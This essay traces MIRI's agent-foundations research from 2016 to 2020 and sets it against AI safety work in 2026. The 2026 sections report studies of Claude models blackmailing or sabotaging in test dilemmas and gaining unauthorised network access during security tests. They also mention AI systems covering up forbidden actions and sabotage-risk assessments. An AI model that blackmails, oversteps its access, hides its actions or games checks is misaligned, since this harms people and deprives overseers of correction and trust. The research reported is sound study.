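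### Theory and training in 2026

Advanced AI came quickly and grew out of the machine learning of 2017, the case in which Dewey had thought HRAD was least likely to apply. Much of his 25 per cent came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different, so by his own reasoning the figure should now be much lower. A contributor to the early work on programs that cooperate by proof seems to agree. In an August 2026 comment on Richard Ngo's retrospective *What just happened*, the contributor wrote that the field does not have much connection to the AIs that companies are now developing, and that it is "only" an extremely fun kind of mathematics and philosophy.

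Developers did choose to have AI learn from people. They train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, then on examples of good behaviour, and then with rewards. Anthropic also uses a written description of the values it wants its Claude models to have, which plays "a crucial role" in training, according to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Modern AI only partly tests Dewey's proposal, because he wanted people to approve of the reasoning itself, whereas much of today's training rewards a model for getting the right result, however it does so.

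Some researchers who work on these models think the results are good so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly describes more capable models as better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

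The best evidence about how far good behaviour carries over to new situations comes from experiments at Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

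They then tried examples in which a person had the dilemma and the AI only gave thoughtful advice. This reduced the rate to about 1 per cent, although the examples looked much less like the test. Training on test-like dilemmas took about 28 times as much text to achieve the same result. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

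This supports Dewey's hope that an AI could learn principles from people and apply them in new situations. In the same work, however, training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A good test score can therefore be weak evidence of good behaviour in other situations, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2013.

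Success also depended on details that nobody seems to have predicted from theory. Claude wrote the advice, then revised each answer to fit the constitution better. Without the revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described a different set of values for each, then gave both models identical training in good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values, so the examples of good behaviour were not enough to determine what the models learned.

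Soares predicted in 2017 that designers without a theory of how an AI pursues objectives would have to rely more on guesswork and trial and error. That fairly describes this research, but the trial and error produced methods that worked. It is also hard to see how logical induction or a better decision theory would have led anyone to revise the advice.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, had become more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes of May, since training can spread good behaviour widely even though developers cannot yet rely on it to do so.

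Dewey was right that informative failures would come before the most dangerous systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet, so bad information partly caused these incidents. Lindsey also mentions AI systems that tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Such cover-ups are a bigger problem for Christiano's crater, because an AI that hides its mistakes is harder for people to correct.

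Dewey had hoped that researchers would learn from such failures whether they needed an HRAD-style theory. They have concluded that they need to understand trained networks. Lindsey's team now investigates what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. This work has become more urgent because the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people have less of it to read. Like MIRI, the team wants to know why a system behaves as it does, but it studies existing systems instead of an ideal one. Even so, it has shifted its focus from fully explaining how networks work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months.

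Dewey's percentages left out a downside of learning from people. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, published in August 2026, Ngo argues that alignment researchers who worked on machine learning helped the three leading AI companies advance towards human-level AI. In the discussion of his earlier retrospective, he defended MIRI's plan as one that "failed gracefully", because it began with theory rather than with building systems that nobody understood. Wei Dai objected that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team, and might have tried if it had had more money. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016, and Dai cited only the earlier plan and a former employee's recollection. If Ngo is right about the companies, the gap between the two approaches is smaller than Dewey's figures suggest, though a plan that fails harmlessly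 still provides no assurance that AI built by other people is safe.

One commenter suggested in 2017 that learned systems might do much of the remaining theoretical work themselves. This now looks much more realistic. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved benchmark scores for all ten kinds of alignment failure it tackled. Anthropic also calls it "enormously challenging" to measure whether alignment research has succeeded. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably also prove a great deal about ideal agents, but someone would have to state the right theorems, which was always the hard part of MIRI's programme.

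Developers still have to decide whether their systems are safe enough to run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky, who had helped Dewey put MIRI's argument into words, was one of the report's four main authors. By summer 2026 the company rated the risk as "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case partly on the claims that the company's models probably do not have strong hidden abilities and very probably do not have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Its reasons include experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and tests of the new models. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models may recognise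 tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

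In 2017 Dewey had agreed with MIRI that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of it that made them confident it was aligned. METR's verdict implies that nobody had such a description for these models. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities also weakens as those abilities grow. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

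## Deconfusion as the aim of research

Dewey had asked how anyone would apply a finished theory of reasoning to a real AI system. In MIRI's November 2018 update, Nate Soares explained that MIRI wanted to clear up confusion about ideas such as "alignment" itself, so that future developers could see what they had to do. He called this deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He said MIRI did not expect solutions to its problems to tell people directly how to build an aligned AI.

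His first example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor defined two collections as the same size if their members can be paired with none left over. Adding eight objects to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on then leaves the size unchanged, because the new objects pair with 1 to 8, the old 1 pairs with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, because taking away every number from 9 upwards leaves eight numbers, while taking away the even numbers leaves infinitely many. The step that led to 8 = 0 is therefore a mistake, and a student can see why without having Cantor's talent.

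The mathematicians of 1700 could not have removed this confusion by proving more theorems, because they lacked the definitions that would have given the theorems a clear meaning. Deconfusion requires less than the complete description of an agent that was the aim of HRAD, since one can avoid the mistake about subtraction while knowing very little about infinite sets. But it goes further than ordinary clarification, in which people say more carefully what they already mean. Cantor found that some infinite collections are larger than others, an idea that had not been part of what anyone meant by "infinity."

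Soares also gave the example of electricity and magnetism. Michael Faraday had good intuitions about them but could convey those intuitions only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell studied this work and turned it into a few equations that any physicist could learn. Faraday's intuitions came from years of experiments, though, so the example also suggests that deconfusion may need plenty of observations.

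Soares asked what it means for an AI system to reason about the real world. Deep Blue and AlphaGo consider only positions on a board, and intuitively neither would take over the world even with enormous computing power. Some of the dangers of AI seem to begin only when a system reasons about the world, so it would help to know when a system does. The system need not include the exact physical universe among the possibilities it considers, because ancient people reasoned well without knowing that physical equations existed. Perhaps it needs a small model of the whole of reality, but Soares could not explain why a hunter-gatherer's beliefs about a forest full of spirits would count as such a model and a chessboard would not. He suspected that his questions were themselves confused.

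### Why the concepts would have to come first

Soares's argument has four steps:

1. Smarter-than-human AI will bring enormous forces of optimisation to bear on the world, and people will have to aim them precisely.
2. Today's concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming" are too vague to allow that much precision.
3. People can build such an AI without better concepts.
4. People therefore need to find better concepts before they build it.

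The first step resembles the way an error in aim grows with distance. An archer whose aim is off by one degree misses by 35 centimetres at 20 metres. Over the distance to the Moon, the same error amounts to about 6,700 kilometres, nearly four times the Moon's radius. But the comparison assumes that nobody can correct the course on the way, and the Apollo crews did correct theirs. Paul Christiano expected a roughly well-behaved AI to accept correction, which would make small initial errors harmless. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticises a related argument by Yudkowsky and Soares that AI built by machine learning will have alien motives and will therefore cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith wants developers to control an AI's options as well as its motives. Developers can aim less precisely if an AI has few ways to do harm, though limiting its options gets harder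 as it becomes more capable.

As evidence for the second step, Soares said that if someone pressed him to explain "optimisation" and "aiming", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) likewise calls "intelligence", "agency" and "optimization" "fairly fuzzy and undertheorized". But people can often use a concept productively before they can define it. Soares himself mentioned that Archimedes did useful work in calculus thousands of years before calculus became a formal subject.

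MIRI may also have caused some of the vagueness itself. Bensinger (2018), in *On MIRI's new research directions*, shared the update on LessWrong, where a commenter, John Maxwell, pointed out that MIRI used "optimisation" in two senses. The first is mathematical and means finding the inputs that give a function its highest or lowest value, such as the settings that give a neural network the fewest errors. The second is an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. This distinction makes it easier to state Soares's worry that optimisation in the first sense may produce a system that optimises in the second, with a target its trainers never chose. It does not show when this will happen, so ordinary clarification removes only part of the confusion.

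The third step now has very strong support. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, and developers have since built highly capable AI by training networks that nobody fully understands. Soares also repeated the agenda's warning that the brains evolution produced have goals other than spreading their genes. Developers have more control than evolution had, because they can choose the training examples, inspect the result and start again.

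The fourth step follows from the other three only if no other method will be good enough and people can find the concepts in time. Soares thought it "very possible" to resolve enough of the confusion before anyone built the AI. But he expected the work to be partly serial, because some confusions cannot clear up until others have, and extra researchers do little to speed up serial work. He added that if deep learning was already close to smarter-than-human AI, most of the benefit of MIRI's research would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. That now looks like the relevant case, which again raises Dewey's question of how anyone would apply the theory.

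### The rocket analogy

A month before the update, MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky. It is set in a world where people have aeroplanes but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute and worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks the pilot can keep the Moon in view and steer.

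Beth's institute is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it forever circles an imaginary Earth that is perfectly round and has no air. She calls this the "tiling positions" problem, an allusion to MIRI's tiling agents. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a real spacecraft from a cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

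Readers can work out the solution. A ball falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, however fast it is moving sideways. Because the Earth is round, its surface also drops away by about 4.9 metres over 7.9 kilometres. A ball moving sideways at 7.9 kilometres a second therefore keeps falling without getting closer to the ground. The same idea explains why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, which puzzles people in Beth's world. An engineer who understands this idea will stop expecting a spacecraft to fly like an aeroplane, although the idea doesn't provide a design for a rocket.

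Beth wants mathematics to raise a launch's chance of success above roughly zero, but she does not expect it to make success certain. She gives an idea that merely sounds as though it might work about a 0 per cent chance of reaching the Moon, and might give 85 per cent to one that is solid, well understood and seems certain to work in good conditions. This closely resembles Muehlhauser's slogan that only an AI its makers have proved correct might work. But instead of a proof, Beth accepts a rigorous argument about a simplified rocket, as long as it is definite enough for someone else to find the flaw in it. The figure of zero is too harsh as a general rule, as the early steam engines show. It makes more sense for a very hard task with no second attempt, and the dialogue says little about why AI would be such a task.

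The analogy also assumes that something like Newton's mechanics exists for minds. Even if such a theory exists, it may not be enough. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that a Moon landing required solving many other problems, many at least as hard as the theory.

### Embedded agency

Around the same time, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) reorganised MIRI's problems around a single confusion about how an agent can reason well when it is part of the world. The difficulties with AIXI fall under this confusion. The later academic version, *Embedded Agency* (2019), also points out that such an agent is made of parts that could be modified and might work against one another.

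MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) shows how the old topics fit under the new headings:

| Earlier topics | Heading in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Naturalized induction, logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models |
| Decision theory | Decision theory |
| Vingean reflection, error tolerance, value specification (most problems) | Robust delegation |
| No separate topic | Subsystem alignment |

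The most revealing change is the new heading "Robust delegation", which treats a person building an AI and an AI building its successor as facing the same problem. Both have to trust something that may be smarter than they are. The earlier agenda had put them in different parts. "Subsystem alignment" covers the danger that part of an AI system will start pursuing a goal of its own.

MIRI worried that current ideas about agents stop working once the agent is part of its world, and that developers would build powerful systems while still relying on those ideas. *Embedded Curiosities*, the conclusion of MIRI's series, warns readers not to look for a direct link between each problem and a particular way that AI could fail. Nobody at MIRI imagined, for example, that a real AI would cause trouble by being "too Bayesian".

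A critic could accept all this and still prefer to work with existing concepts. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls the agenda "highly speculative", because it tries to make the risks of AI manageable by first solving puzzles that people have long failed to solve. The paper instead uses established mathematics to design a safety layer for an agent, including an input that lets people force the agent to switch itself off. This makes progress on a narrow problem without new concepts. However, the proofs apply to a mathematical model of an agent, and someone would still have to show that a trained network fits the model.

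### A new aim or a new name

Deconfusion was largely a new name for an existing aim. In 2016 Yudkowsky had already told Open Philanthropy that most of the benefit of such research came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved. MIRI's 2015 essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* used the rocket analogy and the phrase "rocket alignment". Soares wrote in the update that even the institute's new, unpublished software projects involved the same sort of problem as before, and that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not like them either.

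But MIRI's description of success did change. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI asked for formal understanding, which is knowledge about a particular system, whereas deconfusion is a state of the people who think about AI, and it comes in degrees. Deconfusion isn't enough to determine whether a developer should switch on a given system, though it may be necessary for answering that question sensibly. In this respect it is a weaker standard of assurance than formal understanding, or perhaps only a first step towards such a standard.

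Dewey would have counted logical induction, for example, as a success if it had helped someone predict or fix a fault in an AI system. Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using it and were "not supposed to". He was excited that someone could now write down a sensible way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He called the paper an "artifact witnessing that deconfusion". He thought it also hinted at why mathematicians find it natural to say "probably", which might matter for AI systems that reason about mathematics.

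### Checking from outside

Outsiders have little to judge research by if it does not have to be useful yet. Soares admitted that people would have to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what it makes possible, but said MIRI had long-term ideas about which small achievements are signs of progress. He also thought a good deconfusion result usually sounds obvious once stated, and so does not look impressive, and he knew of nowhere in AI research to publish small reductions in confusion.

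These points explain why real progress might go unnoticed, but a group making no progress could offer the same explanation. People also cannot rely on how clear an idea feels to them. Soares's list of confused statements from 1998 includes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that killing people is wrong, and MIRI's founders had started from much the same assumption.

Each year MIRI rated its progress on each topic from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), based mainly on the topic's most important result. For 2016, when it published its work on logical induction, it gave a 5 to logical uncertainty and naturalized induction. It gave only a 2 to value specification and a 1 to error tolerance, the topics closest to giving an AI good goals and letting people correct it. It had expected a 3 for both. It had expected a 1 for Vingean reflection, which got a 4. Publishing these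 failed predictions was admirable, but MIRI was rating its own work, and the scores suggest that even insiders could not predict which topics would become clearer next.

Soares's account suggests a better test, in which one could teach a set of concepts to people who had no part in creating them, give them new cases and see whether they independently reach the same answers. Soares said that deconfusion spreads from person to person, as Cantor's ideas did, and Beth wants people to be able to predict exactly what a design would do in a given situation and find out that they are wrong. Cantor's definition would do very well on this test, but functional decision theory would probably do badly at present because it has no general rule for deciding when another program counts as a copy of the agent. MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its results made such tests harder to run.

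### Four cases for the research

By 2020, critics and defenders of HRAD often seemed to be arguing about different things. Issa Rice set out to separate the arguments that year, and Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, developed the result into four cases:

| Case | What the research has to provide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that helps with safety | It may also help people build more powerful AI |
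| Deconfusion | Better concepts, with or without a precise theory | Vague ideas are too remote from real systems, or other research clears up confusion too |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up | There is no such theory, or it would not help |
| Prediction | A theory that roughly predicts what any AI will do | Much the same |

Three of the four cases for HRAD include the claim that alignment is hopeless without it. The exception is the first, which doesn't include even the claim that HRAD is better than other research. The deconfusion case is one of the three. The idea that clearer thinking would help is easy to accept, but it gives little support to the claim that nothing else can succeed.

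Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of ideas built on top of it. For example, engineers can use the physics of transistors to design circuits, and then use the circuits to design computers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be this precise. He thought an imprecise theory was too many steps away from the AI that people would eventually build. This is a strong objection to HRAD, but some deconfusion avoids it by being about AI directly. For example, people can benefit from seeing why "we could just unplug it" is a poor answer to AI risk without building further theories on that insight.

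Precise specification requires people to understand only one kind of AI, which they can design for that purpose, while prediction requires a theory that covers every kind, including networks that nobody designed to be understandable. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction case, though they thought critics such as Dewey might have had it in mind. If so, part of Dewey's criticism concerned something MIRI had not promised. But the developers of today's AI did not use MIRI's methods, so a theory that covers only specially designed systems would not explain theirs.

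The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued for a theory that would help predict how programs behave. He compared it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. A rough theory of this kind would not need to predict everything about every possible program, which no method can do.

### Whether rationality has a precise theory

Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, he originally meant a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, but nobody can write a similar equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the whole animal and its environment. Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, which made him sceptical of MIRI's research.

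Some replies defended fitness as a subject for mathematics. Suppose 1 per cent of a population carries a gene variant whose carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 per cent each generation, so the variant reaches half the population after about 460 generations. This theory is precise, but nobody can use it to tell from looking at an animal whether a variant gives a 1 per cent advantage. A theory of agents might similarly explain what follows if a system has a certain goal without helping anyone find out whether a particular network has that goal, which is the urgent question for present-day AI.

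Demski rejected the idea that his work depended on realism. In a comment that Rice and Manheim quote, he wrote that he did not think there was "a true rationality out there in the world", or a true decision theory. He worked on these problems because he was still confused about the things people use such words to describe, and he thought safety work was fairly hopeless while that confusion remained. This defence fits the argument for deconfusion, which does not need a precise theory, but it does not support the argument for precise specification.

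Ngo later changed his mind. In the comments on a 2025 essay, he wrote that he now basically endorsed something very close to the position he had criticised, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics and politics can improve technical work on alignment. A prominent sceptic's change of mind is some evidence for the position, but Ngo also expects to learn from observing real societies, and MIRI's mathematics made little use of such observations.

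### Theory without experiments

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) defended research without experiments. Alex Altair wrote that he spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to create as a test, and he thought existing AI models did not show the relevant behaviour. Like Soares, he cited Alan Turing's theory of computation as a precedent.

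An anonymous critic replied that people remember the abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. The critic also pointed out that researchers can already study people and current AI models as agents, and found it hard to see why anyone should trust a theory about the first really dangerous AI if it explains nothing about either. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists have been unable to test.

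Altair replied that he had not meant "experiments" to include all contact with reality. He constantly asked whether his assumptions were realistic, and he wanted a theory that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years he did not yet have one, and he would not be surprised to need a few more. It is reasonable not to test a theory before it exists, but AI agents have become much more capable since he wrote, so there is now more of the relevant behaviour to observe and less time to finish the theory.

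Cole Wyeth, who also commented on *Agent foundations*, offered a small example of the kind of test the critics wanted. He had predicted that large language models, without further training, would be fairly good at the prediction task that Solomonoff induction solves ideally, and this seems to be true. The result is evidence that idealised theories can help people understand real networks, but it is weaker evidence that MIRI's own discoveries can, because Solomonoff's method is decades older than MIRI. Wyeth called the connection "very loose" and was working on a better example.

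## What MIRI worked on after 2016 and how it turned out

After 2016 MIRI tried twice to bring its research closer to working software. In the first project, it listed safety problems for AI systems that learn from data, but it scaled this work back within about a year. In the second, it looked for a different way to build such systems, but by the end of 2020 its leaders had moved their main efforts elsewhere.

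### Safety problems for machine learning

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch described eight open problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Taylor led the project and set out its three assumptions in a talk, which became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). The assumptions were that advanced AI would look much like a more powerful version of existing machine learning, that it would arrive fairly soon, perhaps within a couple of decades, and that people should build it for large but definite tasks, such as curing cancer. Taylor was not confident of all three. The first has been right so far, and the second looks much more likely than it did then.

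Taylor and colleagues wanted very strong guarantees about how a system behaves, for example that it "makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. Formal understanding, by contrast, was about why a system works.

They illustrated one problem with an old parable. An army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learns to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better system would prompt its operators to say which difference mattered.

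A method called "Knows What It Knows" learning does this. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 possible rules for sorting pictures, one of which is right. It answers only when every rule that still fits the evidence agrees, and otherwise it asks a person. Each reply eliminates at least one rule, so the system asks at most 999 questions and never gives a wrong answer. If it sees an American tank in sunshine, the rule about tanks and the rule about brightness disagree, so it asks. The guarantee holds whatever pictures come next, so the method avoids Yudkowsky's objection to testing, which was that future cases might not resemble past ones.

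However, the right rule has to be on the list from the start, and the list has to be short. If a rule depends on just 100 on-off settings, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible rules, and a limit of that many questions is useless. Efficient methods existed only for small lists and a few simple families of rules. Taylor tried to relax the first condition by allowing the system to start with wrong beliefs, as long as they did not make the truth too improbable, and the early results were encouraging.

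Another problem was the machine-learning version of Soares's diamond puzzle. Suppose a system's goal is to put a sandwich in a room, and a camera, a scale and a human judge check the result. The system could pass by showing the camera a photograph, putting a rock on the scale and tricking the judge. Taylor and colleagues suggested describing each situation by a few numbers that help to predict what the system would observe later, then rewarding the system for getting close to the numbers for a real sandwich. The photograph would fail because moving the camera would reveal the paper.

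A system that plugged itself into a virtual world could still pass, since it would keep seeing a sandwich forever. But just before it plugged itself in, it could still have looked at the room and found no sandwich, so its numbers at that moment should be far from the numbers for a sandwich. If they are 10 units away and can change by only 1 unit per step, they will still be at least 9 units away once it is inside. However, a system that closed off its way back gradually could presumably cover the distance in small steps.

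Taylor and colleagues also wanted AI systems that do not optimize too hard. Asking for any plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips may not be enough, because the first qualifying plan the system finds may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. Taylor had proposed in 2015 that a system should rank its possible plans by their chance of success and pick at random from the top 1 per cent. If one plan in a million is disastrous, disastrous plans make up at most one in 10,000 of the top 1 per cent, even if they all rank near the top. A system that always takes the highest-ranked plan might choose a disaster every time. It is difficult to find a collection of plans that is safe on average and whose top 1 per cent will still achieve the goal.

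In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor explained why the project had made little progress. She was officially in charge but mostly worked on other things, including logical induction. She had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, whereas researchers working on logical uncertainty had felt strongly that a solution must exist and had a clearer sense of what it would look like. She was not sure that the sandwich problem had a recognisable mathematical statement, and her work on relaxing the "Knows What It Knows" conditions now looked like a dead end.

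She and LaVictoire had left by the middle of 2017, according to MIRI's updates that year. *2017 in review* (2018) called the agenda "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's others. MIRI scaled the work back because it was hard, though it still considered the problems highly important. They were closer than most of MIRI's theory to the systems that companies went on to build.

### A replacement for gradient descent

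Early in 2017 MIRI's senior staff decided that human-level AI was likely to come sooner than they had thought. One reason was that AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players without any conceptual breakthrough. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* concluded that advanced AI was also more likely to resemble existing machine learning. But MIRI's most ambitious new project that year was an attempt to replace the method at the centre of machine learning.

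That method, gradient descent, trains a neural network by repeatedly nudging each of its huge number of adjustable settings in whichever direction reduces the network's errors. Nobody has to know what any setting means, which makes the method widely useful but the networks it produces hard to understand. Nate Soares thought an advanced system built on such principles would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made it much more robust. MIRI therefore looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be transparent from the beginning. These foundations could be slower and harder to use than gradient descent, but they had to apply as broadly.

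The new work grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers also tried to find parts of thinking that could be transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and tested some alignment problems in software. One of the few specific questions Soares made public was whether the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser can be capped without loopholes.

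MIRI's researchers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language in which every function has a type that states what it accepts and returns. The computer rejects a program whose types do not match, so researchers get a quick check on whether their ideas fit together. The check catches only some mistakes, because a function that should return the safest plan can have the same type as one that returns the most dangerous plan.

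MIRI expected this work to have room for more staff than its theoretical research, because good engineers could contribute without sharing its researchers' unusual mathematical taste. It set out to hire ten researchers in two years, and one of the first hires was Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. Its spending rose from about $2.1 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

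### Keeping results private

MIRI kept the new work private from the start, and in 2018 it extended the policy to most of its research. Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

Soares worried mainly that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared two kinds of discovery, using interval arithmetic and probability theory as examples. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a room is between 2.9 and 3.1 metres wide and between 3.9 and 4.1 metres long, its area is between 11.31 and 12.71 square metres. This takes more work than multiplying 3 by 4, so nobody can use it to make computers faster, and publishing it is safe. A programmer can also build a network that recognises cats without thinking much about probability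 theory, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

He also said that researchers held back from ideas they might later regret having. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted that many people would benefit from MIRI's half-formed thoughts.

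The danger of publishing was probably smaller than Soares feared. He said that if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, MIRI's ideas were less likely to affect how anyone reached it. MIRI had also worried about whether logical induction was safe to publish, and two years later Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using it. But one harmless result is only weak evidence that the work nobody outside MIRI has seen would also be harmless.

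Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. Other researchers would not be able to build on its results as they appeared, and keeping secrets would create social and practical burdens. The effect on fundraising may have appeared quickly. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that it raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. Several donors had said they disagreed with the policy or could no longer judge the work, though MIRI also listed other possible causes, such as low cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law. Outsiders already found the research difficult to assess, and *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* described it as abstract and "hard to independently judge".

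Secrecy is an even bigger problem for assurance, because a result that outsiders cannot inspect gives them no good reason to feel safe. Levent Alpöge released the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, so anyone with the right software can check it without trusting him or Anthropic. If MIRI had privately found a safe way to build AI, its staff might have had excellent grounds for confidence, but everyone else would have had to take their word for it. Soares expected to release the findings once they were clear enough to be useful, so he was accepting this drawback temporarily.

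Confidential review is a partial remedy. Christiano and Dewey assessed logical induction before MIRI published it, much as METR later read Anthropic's internal risk report. But the public then has to trust the reviewers, and other researchers still cannot use the result or look for mistakes in it. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) still described Soares's paper on the tiling problem as forthcoming, six months after he announced his solution.

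### Forecasts of progress

MIRI did give outsiders one unusual way to check its work. Each year from 2015 to 2018, Soares or Scott Garrabrant predicted each topic's score on MIRI's five-point progress scale, and MIRI later published the scores it gave itself. Each pair in this table, which uses MIRI's figures, shows the forecast first and then the score.

| Topic | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
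| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Eight of the 15 forecasts were exactly right, but that is less impressive than it sounds. The ten forecasts for 2016 and 2017 missed by a total of ten points. Anyone who had simply repeated each topic's score from the year before would have missed by seven. (This is a rough comparison, since MIRI did not intend people to add the scores together.)

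When MIRI regrouped its topics in 2018, its forecasting record looked better than it was. The last three rows mostly became one topic, robust delegation, with a forecast of 3 and a score of 4 for 2016. MIRI warned that the regrouping hid several large errors in opposite directions.

Garrabrant's forecasts for 2018 were too high for three of the five new topics and right for the other two. Work on how an agent can model a world that contains it scored 1 against a forecast of 3, decision theory 2 against 3, and robust delegation 1 against 2. But the scores covered only what MIRI had published, and more of the year's research stayed private than he had expected, so they were a poor guide to MIRI's overall progress. MIRI made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

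### The verdict of 2020

For two years, outsiders knew little about the new projects beyond MIRI's general descriptions. In May 2019, MIRI called its progress on them "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, though much slower than it would have liked. That December, it again reported steady progress but said it was disappointed with the concrete results.

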